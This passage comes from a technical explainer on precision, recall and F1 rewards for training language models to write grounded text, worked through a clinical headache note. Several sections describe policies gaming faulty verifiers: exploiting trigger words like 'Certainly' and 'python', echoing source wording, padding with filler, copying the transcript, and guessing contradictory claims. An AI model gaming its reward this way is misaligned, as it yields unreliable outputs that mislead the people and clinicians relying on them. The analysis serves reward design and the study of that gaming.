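| --- | --- | --- | --- |
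| News summaries (CNN) | 97.4% | 63.2% | 0.34 |
| Interview summaries | 97.7% | 52.9% | 0.45 |
| Meeting summaries | 97.3% | 35.3% | 0.62 |
| Answers from retrieved passages (RAGTruth) | 92.7% | 21.1% | 0.72 |
| Answers to experts' questions (ExpertQA) | 70.1% | 48.7% | 0.21 |
| Average of all 11 datasets | 89.1% | 33.4% | 0.56 |

This example uses the average rates, rounded to *a* = 0.89 and *b* = 0.33, and assumes that errors don't depend on how a claim is worded. The headache note has a true precision of 0.875 and an expected measured precision of 0.33 + 0.56 × 0.875 = 0.82. A second note with all eight claims supported would have an expected measured precision of 0.89. The true gap of 0.125 shrinks to an expected measured gap of 0.07, but the better note still has the higher expected score.

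With only eight verdicts per note, chance also has a large effect on which note scores higher. If the errors are independent, the better note scores higher in about 53% of comparisons, ties in 28% and scores lower in 19%. Correct comparisons still outnumber wrong ones by more than two to one, so training moves in the right direction, but more slowly.

Now suppose that the verifier accepts claims more readily when they echo the source's vocabulary, with *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.80. These rates are invented for illustration. Rewriting the headache note in this style, without correcting the false allergy claim, raises its expected score from 0.82 to 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.875 = 0.93. Correcting the claim but keeping the plain wording raises it only to 0.89. Even a note with two invented claims out of eight would have an expected score of 0.91 in the echoing style, higher than a flawless note in plain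 wording. Once the policy has adopted the echoing style, the slope is 0.15, so correcting one of the eight claims raises the expected score by less than 0.02.

### Training with noisy verifiers

Experiments in mathematics and programming, where researchers can compare a faulty verifier with a correct one, largely support this. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed a reward of 1 or 0 for a whole answer, with random errors. Training compares answers to the same question, so the constant *b* cancels out and *a* − *b* remains. They predict that the policy improves if this difference is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. A three-billion-parameter model learning to write Python behaved this way when they corrupted its rewards.

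In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that models can tolerate a lot of random noise. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test even when the rewards were reversed for 40% of questions; it reached 75.9% with correct rewards. A reversal rate of 40% gives *a* − *b* = 0.2, far below the average for current claim verifiers. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a reversal rate of 30%, although in theory it should only have learned more slowly.

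Random wrong acceptances did slightly more harm than random wrong rejections in Rad and colleagues' experiments. With *a* − *b* fixed at 0.3, the policy reached 14.6 when most errors were wrong acceptances and 16.0 when most were wrong rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors. The difference is small and comes from one programming task, but it favours a somewhat stricter threshold than the one with the best balanced accuracy.

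Verifier errors that depend on an answer's wording can do far more damage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums with decimals and built faults into a correct verifier. One version accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another any answer containing "python". Gupta and Joshi list the resulting accuracies as 85.6% with a correct verifier, 64.3% with the "Certainly" fault and 0.6% with the "python" fault.

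The policies learned a different style of writing with each trigger word. After "Certainly", the policy wrote ordinary arithmetic that was mostly correct, but the verifier soon accepted nearly everything, so the policy had little left to learn from. After "python", it wrote imitation code followed by an invented output. Egashira and colleagues attribute the outcome to how often the model used the trigger before training and whether answers containing it tended to be correct.

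A verifier with a lower error rate did not always lead to better results. Egashira and colleagues tested one that accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the correct one, and training stalled at a mediocre level. When they had it accept wrong answers on only one side, it made fewer errors at the start, but the final results were worse, probably because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate.

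Wrong rejections were less harmful because the policy could learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every correct answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. That change was still unwanted, and a policy writing clinical notes might similarly learn to avoid negations because the verifier misreads them.

These faults were artificial, and real ones aren't always exploited. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines programming tests that let some wrong programs pass. According to Gupta and Joshi, the gaps inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but barely affected accuracy on new problems, and the reward from wrong programs didn't grow over 800 training steps. Language models used as judges have a worse record, and some policies have learned to get high scores from them with stock phrases. In one study in the review, training with judges that were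 at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Random errors at 81% accuracy should only have slowed learning, so those judges' errors probably followed a pattern.

The verifier's error rates can also change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's, so *b* was 0.32 for the weak model and 0.83 for the strong one. With *a* at 0.89, the slope would fall from 0.57 to 0.06. Testing the verifier only on the untrained policy's notes would not reveal this change.

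It is uncertain how far this applies to claim-based rewards, since most of the experiments involve mathematics and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. If Egashira and colleagues' explanation does apply, echoing the source is more likely to stall training than to wreck it, because models already echo sources often and a claim in the source's words is usually correct.

### Where the evidence comes from

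A supplied document, such as the headache dialogue, contains everything the note should be based on, so any claim it doesn't support is ungrounded. Checking claims against a fixed archive or a live search adds a retrieval step, which can fail. If the search misses the relevant page, the verifier can't distinguish a true claim from an invented one.

The formula can account for failed searches. If the search finds the evidence for a true claim with probability *s*, and the verifier otherwise accepts the claim only at rate *b*, the overall acceptance rate for true claims is *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*, and the slope shrinks to *s*(*a* − *b*). If the search succeeds 80% of the time, the slope in the example falls from 0.56 to 0.45. Searches probably fail more often for obscure people and diseases, because the web covers them less well than famous people and common diseases. A policy can therefore get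 more reward by choosing well-documented facts.

An archive gives every response to a question the same evidence, while a live search covers more but may return different pages from day to day. For Binary RAR, Chen, Asai and colleagues searched for a reference answer to each question in advance and saved up to ten web pages. During training, a word-matching search picks eight passages from those pages. The archive may have no evidence for a correct detail that is missing from the reference answer, which is one reason to penalise only contradictions.

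If the search returns a page that is wrong, a more accurate verifier only accepts the page's errors more reliably.

Prompted models have the opposite weakness, because their own knowledge can override the source. Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4o-mini Wikipedia articles altered to contain false statements. In 3.1% of cases, it rated a true summary that contradicted the article above a false one that matched it. With unaltered articles, it preferred the unsupported summary in only 0.2% of cases. The model is old and the problem is uncommon, but the problem affects the unusual details that are most important to preserve in a medical record, such as a patient's report of taking a drug at a strange dose.

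### Are the rewards deterministic?

Jhaveri and colleagues call their rewards "deterministic" and credit this with making training reproducible. A deterministic reward would always give the same note the same score. The F1 formula is deterministic once the verdicts are known, and the reference claims stay fixed because GPT-4o extracts them only once. But GPT-4o must still extract and judge the claims in each new note. A language model can answer the same prompt differently when it samples words at random, and a hosted model can vary slightly even with random sampling turned off. Providers also change and withdraw models, which is why Hobbs and Hinson warn that an exact rerun of their own test may be impossible.

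A single verifier error can change a note's reward. Jhaveri and colleagues multiply F1 by 10, so the headache note's reward is 7.1. Wrongly accepting the allergy claim would raise it to 7.5, and wrongly rejecting one of the seven supported claims would lower it to 6.7. Their training compares only three notes per dialogue, so a change of this size could decide whether a note counts as better or worse than average.

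A team could make the verdicts repeatable by running a fixed version of a small verifier on its own computers, with no random choice of words. This would help other researchers reproduce the training, but the verdicts could still be wrong. Errors could even become easier to exploit, because a phrase that fooled the verifier once would fool it every time. Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the policy did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

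## Deciding what a complete text should contain

Claim precision requires only the text and its source, but claim recall also requires a list of reference claims, which determines what the policy learns to include. For the headache visit, a person could write the ten claims by hand and leave out the bus. Training requires such lists for thousands of dialogues or questions, so researchers either generate them automatically or replace them with something simpler.

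### Claims extracted from the source

Jhaveri and colleagues use the stored list of claims that GPT-4o extracts from each dialogue, so no doctor has to write the list. They weight all claims equally and mention only as a possible extension that a clinic could reweight them to suit its own preferences, such as brevity or complete billing information.

The drawback is that a conversation contains much that doesn't belong in a note. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports on 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote on primary care consultations. The transcripts averaged 110 sentences and the notes 29.

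An extractor that lists everything in the headache dialogue would add two claims, that the patient came by bus and that she didn't want to drive. The example note mentions the bus, so it would cover 7 of 12 reference claims and have an F1 of 0.70, which would fall to 0.63 if the bus sentence were deleted. With the original ten claims, the same deletion lowers F1 only from 0.712 to 0.706. An unfiltered list therefore gives the model as much recall for recording the bus ride as for recording the emergency instruction.

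The extractor can also misread the conversation. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a mock consultation in which a clinician suggested a thumb splint but then chose a wrist brace. A commercial AI scribe recorded the splint as applied. If an extractor made this mistake, a correct note would lose recall for leaving out the splint. Because the list is stored, the policy would get the same wrong signal every time the dialogue came up.

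Some indirect evidence suggests that extraction loses information. When Asgari's team had GPT-4 break the transcript into facts before writing the note, major omissions across 25 notes rose from 24 to 47 and major hallucinations from 4 to 25, compared with a structured prompt that skipped this step. The model dates from 2023, and some of the errors may have arisen while it was writing the notes rather than extracting the facts.

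### Claims from a human-written text

DocLens originally took its reference claims from a human-written note. Xie and colleagues assume that the doctor included only important information in this note, which makes it reasonable to extract every fact from it.

The doctor may also have left out important facts. Suppose the doctor's note on the headache visit doesn't mention the nausea or the mother's migraines. The list shrinks to eight claims, and the model's recall rises from 6/10 to 6/8 without any change to its note. A more complete note that included both facts would gain no recall and would lose precision, because DocLens also measures precision against the human-written note.

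Human-written notes often leave things out. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study in which such notes averaged one error and four omissions. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) tested seven commercial products in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* and used the transcript as their standard, partly because human-written summaries vary so much. Using human-written notes as the standard is also expensive, since an expert must write one for every training dialogue.

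### A fixed number of facts

An open question such as "Tell me about Marie Curie" has no single source to extract claims from. Wei and colleagues, who developed SAFE, proposed in 2024 to set a target number of facts, *K*, instead of listing them. If a text contains *S* supported claims:

*Recall@K* = the smaller of 1 and *S*/*K*

*F1@K* is the harmonic mean of this number and claim precision. The table compares a long answer containing some errors with a short answer containing none.

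| K | F1@K with 40 supported and 10 unsupported claims | F1@K with 20 supported claims and no others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 64 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 128 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

The long answer has a precision of 0.8. Its recall is 1 at *K* = 32 and 40/64 = 0.625 at *K* = 64. The short answer scores higher than the long one at *K* = 16 but lower at every larger value in the table, although neither text has changed.

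Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) point out in *Beyond Precision* that the right value of *K*, the target number of facts, depends on the question and on how much detail the reader wants. They add that Wei and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims from a group of models, so the target depends on the models under evaluation.

Recall@K also doesn't depend on which supported facts the text contains. A biography of Marie Curie could reach full recall with 64 true statements about her addresses and travels and never mention her Nobel Prizes. In training, any supported claim raises recall until the text has *K* of them, which rewards the policy for padding short answers.

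### Facts the model can already state

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, build the list from the model's own knowledge. They start with a base model, which has learned from large amounts of text but has no further training in answering questions. The preparation has four steps:

1. The base model answers each question eight times, with enough randomness to vary the answers.
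2. An extractor collects the claims from all eight answers.
3. A larger model checks each claim against Wikipedia and labels it supported, refuted or lacking enough information.
4. A filter removes duplicates and unimportant items from the supported claims, leaving a checklist of ten or eleven facts on average.

During training, a verifier compares the policy's answer with the checklist and marks each item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. The first two rewards are:

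*R_recall* = consistent items / all items

*R_precision* = consistent items / (consistent items + contradicted items)

This precision covers only the facts on the checklist, so it can't detect an invented claim about anything else. A third reward, *R_truth*, covers the whole answer. A small model trained on the supported and refuted claims estimates how likely each claim in the answer is to be true, and *R_truth* is the average of these estimates. No search takes place during training. The best weights were:

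*R* = ¼ *R_recall* + ¼ *R_precision* + ½ *R_truth*

The full reward also includes a small term for general answer quality and penalties for excessive length and wrong format. Suppose an answer agrees with six of ten checklist items, contradicts one and omits three. Its recall is 0.60 and its precision is 6/7, or about 0.86. If its claims have an average truth estimate of 0.80, the factual reward is 0.76.

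Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B with different weights. They tested it on FActScore's biographies, LongWiki's questions drawn from Wikipedia articles, and LongFact's prompts for long factual answers.

| Weights (recall, precision, truth) | FActScore | LongWiki Recall@32 | LongWiki precision | LongWiki F1@32 | LongFact F1@64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, no training | 46.8% | 0.661 | 0.435 | 0.511 | 0.637 |
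| ⅓, ⅔, 0 | 48.8% | 0.678 | 0.424 | 0.508 | 0.695 |
| ¼, ¼, ½ | 61.2% | 0.681 | 0.552 | 0.568 | 0.733 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 69.6% | 0.369 | 0.724 | 0.422 | 0.685 |

With the truth reward alone, the model made fewer errors but covered much less. With the checklist alone, it covered slightly more on LongWiki, but its precision didn't improve. Combining the two rewards improved both precision and coverage, and beat training on FActScore itself, which reached 54.8% on the biographies and 0.663 on LongFact. Models with 7 and 32 billion parameters gained 18 and 19 points on FActScore. Computing the reward took about 2 seconds per answer, compared with 10.6 for FActScore.

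The tests are not fully independent of the training. The model that judged the answers, Qwen2.5-72B, had also labelled the training claims, and the FActScore test used the same copy of Wikipedia as the training. A few of the reported averages are also inconsistent. For a version trained from a different starting model, Li and colleagues report a LongWiki recall of 0.663, a precision of 0.597 and an F1 of 0.651. An answer's F1 can't exceed the midpoint of its precision and recall, so these figures can't all be averages over the same answers. The results in the table don't have this inconsistency.

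GPT-4.1 also compared each trained model's answers with the base model's for factuality and comprehensiveness. On Factory, a set of difficult prompts, it chose the checklist-only model's answers 81.5% of the time, the balanced model's 65.5% and the truth-only model's 15.3%. The ranking by precision was the reverse, with scores of 0.27, 0.35 and 0.49 respectively. Missing content apparently affected GPT-4.1's judgments more than errors did.

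The main weakness of this method is that the checklist can only contain facts that the base model states correctly in at least one of its eight answers. The model isn't penalized for omitting any other fact, however important. Li and colleagues accept this limit because they want the model to express what it has already learned, rather than to learn new facts. The method would be risky for medical notes, because if all eight of the base model's drafts left out the emergency instruction, the checklist would leave it out too.

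### A rubric for each prompt

A rubric can separate essential points from useful extras. In *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each write a rubric for every prompt, and a third model merges the two into a list of at most 25 points. Each point is either required or optional. While any required point is missing:

*Coverage* = 0.8 × required points covered / all required points

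Once the answer covers every required point:

*Coverage* = 0.8 + 0.2 × optional points covered / all optional points

Suppose a rubric for the headache visit has six required points: the duration, the diagnosis, the prescription, the emergency instruction, the use of ibuprofen, and its failure to help. The side of the headache, the sensitivity to light, the nausea, and the mother's migraines are optional. The example note covers four of the six required points, so its coverage is 0.67. Adding the emergency instruction would raise it to 0.83. Adding the nausea would not change it, because that point is optional.

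This makes the label "required" very important, but the merging step applies it to any point that either model considers required. One dubious required point can then block all credit for optional ones. Wang and colleagues chose the two rubric writers after a pilot with 75 questions, in which the rubrics covered the content of answers from a range of other models. This shows that the lists are broad, but not that an expert would choose the same points. Coverage also doesn't measure whether claims are supported, so a rubric-based reward still needs a separate term for grounding.

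### Weighting facts by importance

Jafari and colleagues replace the two categories with a continuous weight. They retrieve documents for a question, extract facts from them and merge duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 on relevance, meaning how directly it answers the question, and on salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The ratings *r* and *s* are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and added:

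*Weight* = α(*r* − 1)/4 + β(*s* − 1)/4

*Weighted recall* = total weight of the covered facts / total weight of all facts

The constants α and β set the balance between the two ratings, and both are 1 in the main version. A fact rated 1 on both scales has zero weight, so the bus would not count even if the extractor listed it.

With equal weights, the headache note and a second note that replaced the side of the headache with the emergency instruction both had an F1 of 0.712. If the diagnosis, the prescription and the emergency instruction are rated 5 on both scales, they each have a weight of 2. If the other seven claims are rated 3, they each have a weight of 1. The first note then covers 8 of the total weight of 13 and the second covers 9, so weighted recall is 0.62 for the first and 0.69 for the second. With precision unchanged at 0.875, F1 is 0.72 for the first note and 0.77 for the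 second, which is the one a doctor would prefer.

Jafari and colleagues used this method to measure how much six language models leave out. With all facts weighted equally, the models covered 3% to 11% of the reference facts in biographies, 30% to 44% on LongFact and 4% to 9% on LongForm, a collection of varied writing tasks. They were more reliable on the few most important facts than on the full list. Writing more claims increased coverage only slightly. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote about 60 claims per answer and covered 44.4% of the facts, while GPT-4o-mini wrote about 38 and covered 42.6%, with higher precision.

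These figures probably exaggerate how much the models omit. Precision was also very low, at 6% to 14% for biographies, whereas ChatGPT scored 58% on biographies in the original FActScore study. Most of the failed claims were merely absent from the retrieved documents, which suggests that retrieval found only part of the relevant evidence. Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do much better on precision than recall, but three of the six had higher recall than precision on LongFact. All six models are small or old by late 2026 standards, so the study gives little information about the best current models.

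### Equal or unequal weights in a clinical note

Doctors consider some omissions more serious than others. In the Davis pilot, they rated the severity of a missing mention of a supplement as 1 out of 5 and that of a missing mention of a CT scan as 5. Claim recall that weights all claims equally deducts the same amount for both. Three studies report how often errors of each kind were serious.

| Study | Notes | Omissions | Serious omissions | Hallucinations | Serious hallucinations |
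| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asgari and colleagues | 450, by GPT-4 | 1,712 | 286 (17%) | 191 | 84 (44%) |
| Draper and colleagues | 56, by seven scribes | 83.8% of all errors | 5.3% of omissions | 7.8% of all errors | 18.8% of hallucinations |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356, by one scribe | In 64 notes | In 7 notes | In 41 notes | In 9 notes |

In all three studies, a hallucination was two to three and a half times as likely to be serious as an omission, though the studies defined "serious" differently. Asgari and colleagues counted an error as serious if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, while the other two studies required a rating of at least 4 out of 5.

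Omissions can still do more harm in total because there are so many of them. The rates of 1.47% and 3.45% from Asgari's study understate how much more common omissions were, because the first is a share of the sentences in the notes and the second is a share of the much more numerous sentences in the transcripts. There were 0.42 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions per note, or about nine omissions for every hallucination. Serious omissions outnumbered serious hallucinations by more than three to one. In the test by Draper and colleagues, omissions made up 60% of severe errors.

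The Davis pilot is the exception, as it found slightly more serious hallucinations than serious omissions. Physicians in the study by Taylor and colleagues usually rated the drafts a few hours after the visit, when a missing detail may be easier to overlook than an invented one. The survey also defined an omission as something the physician would have included, so the count depends on each physician's idea of a complete note.

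Error rates vary widely with the material and the method of counting. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, found hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries and omissions in 47%, but only three errors in the study had the potential for permanent harm. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%, with Asgari's figure at the bottom. In Draper's test, the median number of errors was zero for a headache consultation with a clear diagnosis and five for a rash with an uncertain one. All these results come from older models, so the relative severity of the errors is probably more informative than the rates.

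The severity ratings support weighting claims unequally. Between 83% and 95% of the omissions were not serious, so a policy rewarded for equal-weight recall can get most of its improvement by adding minor details.

However, the ratings don't determine what the weights should be. Draper and colleagues tried two scales for errors with an average severity of *w*. The first used *w* itself, and the second used *e*^*w* − *e*. A fatal omission (severity 5) counts as much as two and a half negligible ones (severity 2) on the first scale, and as much as 31 on the second. A reward built on the second scale would depend almost entirely on a few claims per visit, and one wrong verdict on any of them could decide which note the training reinforces.

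Equal weights also avoid the need for another language model to rate importance. Its ratings can be wrong, and a detail that seems minor today may matter at the next visit. The mother's migraines add little once the doctor has made the diagnosis, but they could help another doctor who later questions it. Draper and colleagues advise clinicians to check for missing psychosocial details, which a model might well rate as unimportant. If the reward gave these details almost no weight, the policy would have little reason to keep them.

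The observed omissions may also understate how much facts vary in importance, because scribes rarely leave out facts like the main diagnosis. If models already include the most important facts, as Jafari's results suggest, weighted recall will be high before training and differ little between most notes. Equal weights would then give the policy more to learn from, but mostly about minor facts. A moderate scheme seems safest for clinical notes. It would remove small talk, give extra weight to medication changes, planned tests and emergency instructions, and keep a meaningful weight for everything else.

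## How an F1 reward trades precision against recall

A policy can raise its F1 by dropping unsupported claims, which improves precision (*P*), or by covering more reference claims, which improves recall (*R*). The slopes of F1, meaning how much it rises for a small rise in one of the two numbers, show which pays more:

*Slope for precision* = 2*R*² / (*P* + *R*)²

*Slope for recall* = 2*P*² / (*P* + *R*)²

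Each slope depends on the square of the other number, so F1 rises more when the lower number improves than when the higher one improves by the same amount. Jhaveri and colleagues started from a model with an average precision of 0.8436 and an average recall of 0.6460. The slopes there are 0.38 for precision and 0.64 for recall, so a one-point gain in recall raises F1 about as much as a 1.7-point gain in precision. The slopes don't determine which number will rise more during training, because one may be easier to improve. Both rose by about five points.

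Single edits to the headache note show the same imbalance. Deleting the invented claim about allergies, a false assurance that could affect a prescription, raises F1 from 0.712 to 0.750. Adding the missing nausea raises F1 from 0.712 to 0.783, so the policy gains nearly twice as much from that edit.

### When an uncertain claim is worth writing

When a claim is uncertain, for instance because the patient mumbled, the reward determines whether the policy should write it anyway.

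The calculation is simplest with one-to-one matching, where each supported claim in the text covers exactly one reference claim and no two cover the same one. Let *S* be the number of supported claims, *T* the number of claims written and *N* the number of reference claims. Precision is then *S*/*T*, recall is *S*/*N*, and:

*F1* = 2*S* / (*T* + *N*)

Adding a claim raises *T* by one, and raises *S* by one with probability *p*, the chance that the claim is right. The expected F1 becomes 2(*S* + *p*) / (*T* + *N* + 1). This is higher than the current F1 when *p* exceeds *S*/(*T* + *N*), which is half the current F1.

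*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves the corresponding result for classifiers, programs that decide whether each item belongs to a category. To maximise F1, a classifier should accept an item if its probability of belonging is at least half the best achievable F1. Since F1 can't exceed 1, this threshold is never above 0.5.

A claim is worth writing under a precision-only reward only if *p* exceeds the current precision, and under a recall-only reward whenever *p* is above zero.

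The headache note doesn't quite fit one-to-one matching, because the bus claim is supported but covers no reference claim. Calculated directly, F1 is 0.712 without an added reference claim, 0.783 if the added claim is right, and 0.677 if it is wrong. Adding the claim therefore raises expected F1 if its probability of being right is above about 0.33, whereas the threshold under precision alone is 0.875. If the policy assigns a probability of 0.5 to the patient having reported nausea, including that claim raises expected F1 to 0.730 but lowers expected precision to 0.833.

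This low threshold applies only to claims that would cover a reference claim. Any other claim can't raise recall, so including it raises expected F1 only if its chance of being supported exceeds the current precision. F1 therefore encourages guessing mainly about the points a complete note should contain, where a wrong guess can do the most harm.

Two contradictory claims can even earn a higher F1 than leaving the detail out. The example note would score 0.632 if it omitted the side of the headache, but 0.677 if it included both "left" and "right", provided the verifier still counted the left side as covered.

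The threshold also falls with the score. At an F1 of 0.3, a claim with a 15% chance of being right is worth writing, so the reward encourages guessing most where the policy does worst. Lipton and colleagues describe the extreme case, a classifier that can't distinguish between items. Suppose that ten of 100 candidate claims are right and the policy can't distinguish them from the rest. Writing ten at random gives an expected F1 of 0.10, and writing all 100 gives 0.18. Lipton and colleagues consider this behaviour undesirable and warn that a program tagging medical articles could assign rare subject terms frequently just because it had lost the information needed to predict them.

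These calculations show what would maximise the expected reward, but training may not find it. A policy given the headache dialogue should be nearly certain about most claims, so the threshold matters mainly for unclear speech and inferences. It matters much more when a model answers from memory.

### Choosing beta

F-beta, written *F*β, is a version of F1 with an adjustable balance:

*F*β = (1 + β²)*PR* / (β²*P* + *R*)

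*F*β equals precision at β = 0 and F1 at β = 1, and it approaches recall as β grows. With one-to-one matching, the break-even probability is *F*β/(1 + β²).

The same threshold follows from a result proved in *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures* (Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet, 2015). Maximising *F*β is equivalent to minimising the total penalty for errors when each omission carries a penalty of 1 + β² − *F* and each false claim a penalty of *F*, where *F* is the best achievable score. Writing a claim lowers the expected omission penalty by *p*(1 + β² − *F*) and raises the expected false-claim penalty by (1 − *p*)*F*, so it reduces the expected total when *p* exceeds *F*/(1 + β²).

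| Reward | Break-even probability for a reference claim in the headache note |
| --- | --- |
| Precision (β = 0) | 0.875 |
| *F*β with β = 0.5 | 0.62 |
| F1 (β = 1) | 0.33 |
| *F*β with β = 2 | 0.11 |
| Recall alone | Any chance above 0 |

With β = 1, the penalty is 2 − *F* for an omission and *F* for a false claim. Because *F* is at most 1, F1 never penalizes a false claim more than an omission. If false claims do more damage than omissions, the reward needs a β below 1. At β = 0.5 and a score of 0.8, the penalty is 0.80 for a false claim and 0.45 for an omission.

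If a team weighted errors by the severity ratios from the three clinical studies, with a hallucination counting two to three and a half times as much as an omission, it would need a β between about 0.17 and 0.45 at a score of 0.8. This range is only a rough guide, because the relative weight of the two errors changes during training. With β = 0.45, a false claim counts twice as much as an omission at a score of 0.8 and about five times as much near a perfect score. No choice of β can raise the threshold for including a claim above the text's current precision, so a team that wants only near-certain claims from a weak model needs an extra penalty for false claims.

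The right balance also depends on the use. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation*, note that screening exams often need higher recall, to avoid missing abnormalities, while diagnostic tests may need higher precision, to avoid false alarms.

Changing β can reverse the ranking of texts written from the same source. Suppose the policy writes three notes on the headache visit. The short note has five claims, all supported and all on the reference list. The example note has the same eight claims as before. The long note has those eight plus the nausea and a second invented claim.

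| Note | Precision | Recall | F1 | *F*β with β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| Example | 0.875 | 0.60 | 0.712 | 0.802 |
| Long | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.747 | 0.778 |

F1 ranks the long note above the short one, as recall alone does, while β = 0.5 ranks the short note first, as precision alone does. The order reverses at a β of about 0.66. Training with F1 would therefore reinforce the long note, including its two invented claims, over the short note, which has none.

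Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?*, studied this effect in rankings of classifiers. *F*β produced 44 different rankings of 16 entries in a medical imaging contest as β increased. The ranking was halfway between those of precision and recall at β = 0.426, and it matched the recall ranking from β = 1.508 upwards. They conclude that F1 is rarely the best compromise. Before training on claim F1, a team could score several notes per dialogue from the untrained policy and check whether precision and recall both affect the F1 ranking.

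### What the formula leaves out

Suppose the policy adds eight supported claims to the headache note that cover no new reference claims, such as "The doctor asked about nausea". The note now has support for 15 of its 16 claims, so precision rises to 0.9375. Recall stays at 0.60, and F1 rises from 0.712 to 0.732. More filler can't raise F1 above 0.75, the score of a note with perfect precision and the same recall. Covering one more reference claim would raise F1 more, but adding filler carries almost no risk of error.

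Copying the dialogue gets a much higher reward. If the policy outputs the whole dialogue as its note, the dialogue supports every claim in the note, and the note covers every reference claim. The F1 is therefore 1, even though the note saves the doctor no reading.

Both loopholes exist because a claim in the note needs support from the dialogue but doesn't have to match anything on the reference list. The one-to-one formula closes them, since filler raises *T* without raising *S*. The eight extra claims would then lower the headache note's score from 0.67 to 0.46. Copying an average transcript from Asgari's study (110 claims, at one per sentence) would score only about 0.42 against the 29 claims of an average note.

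One-to-one matching penalises any useful detail that is not on the list. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) uses an *F*β reward that combines recall on a rubric with a precision measure that favours necessary, factually correct content. This reward also discourages padding, but a person or model has to judge what is necessary.

F1 depends only on how many claims the text makes, how many of those have support, how many reference claims there are, and how many of those the text covers. Shuffling the sentences leaves the score unchanged, even if the text becomes hard to follow. Every error counts the same, whether it is a wrong drug or a wrong bus number. Relevance affects the score only through the choice of reference claims, and F1 does not penalize length as long as the text's claims have support.

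A separate reward term can limit length. *SUMONE* (2026) describes a model that summarises an AI agent's history for later use. Its reward adds precision and recall for content reconstructed from the summary, then subtracts a penalty proportional to the summary's length, because precision and recall alone may favour overly long summaries. A length penalty would stop copying from increasing the reward, but it would also penalise useful sentences, so its size needs tuning.

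### Sums, products and gates

A reward can also combine precision and recall as a weighted sum, *wP* + (1 − *w*)*R*, or a product, *PR*. A gate sets the reward to zero below a threshold, and Jhaveri and colleagues use a threshold of 0.6 in one version of their training. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use *S*/(*T* + 1), which is almost the same as precision. The table compares these rewards on five notes about the headache visit. In the last column, *S* includes every supported claim.

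| Note | F1 | Equal-weight sum | Product | F1 with a gate at 0.6 | *S*/(*T* + 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One correct claim | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Short note, five correct claims | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Example note | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Example note with eight filler claims | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| All ten reference claims and 30 inventions | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.24 |

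The equal-weight sum gives 0.63 to a note in which three quarters of the claims are invented, not far below the 0.74 for the example note. A weighted sum trades precision for recall at a fixed rate, so high recall can make up for very low precision. F1 can't exceed twice the lower of precision and recall. *Eat Your Precision* justifies the harmonic mean on the grounds that more coverage can't compensate for arbitrarily low precision.

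Like F1, the product of precision and recall falls to zero when either does, but it reacts less strongly to imbalance between them. At the clinical study's starting point, a point of recall is worth 1.3 points of precision under the product and 1.7 under F1. For an uncertain reference claim in the example note, the break-even probability is 0.38 under the product and 0.46 under the equal-weight sum.

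Piérard and colleagues found in a theoretical analysis that *F*β meets a set of conditions for meaningful performance rankings for every β. The arithmetic mean of precision and recall doesn't meet them, and neither does the geometric mean, which ranks texts the same way as the product. But the conditions are for comparing classifiers, so failing them doesn't show that a sum or product would train a language model badly.

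A gate that gives no reward below a minimum F1 encourages guessing just below that threshold and strongly discourages it at or just above it. With a threshold of 0.60, one-to-one matching and ten reference claims, a text with nine claims, five of them right, has an F1 of 0.53 and gets no reward. One more correct claim would raise its F1 to 0.60, and a wrong one would lose nothing, so any guess is worth making. A text with ten claims, six of them right, has an F1 of exactly 0.60. A wrong addition would reduce its reward to zero, so a guess raises the expected reward only if its chance of being right exceeds 90%.

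The extra 1 in *S*/(*T* + 1) prevents division by zero when a text has no claims. It also creates a small incentive to write more, since one correct claim scores 0.50, ten score 0.91 and 30 score 0.97. But this reward doesn't compare the text against a list of reference claims, so filler counts as much as important facts.

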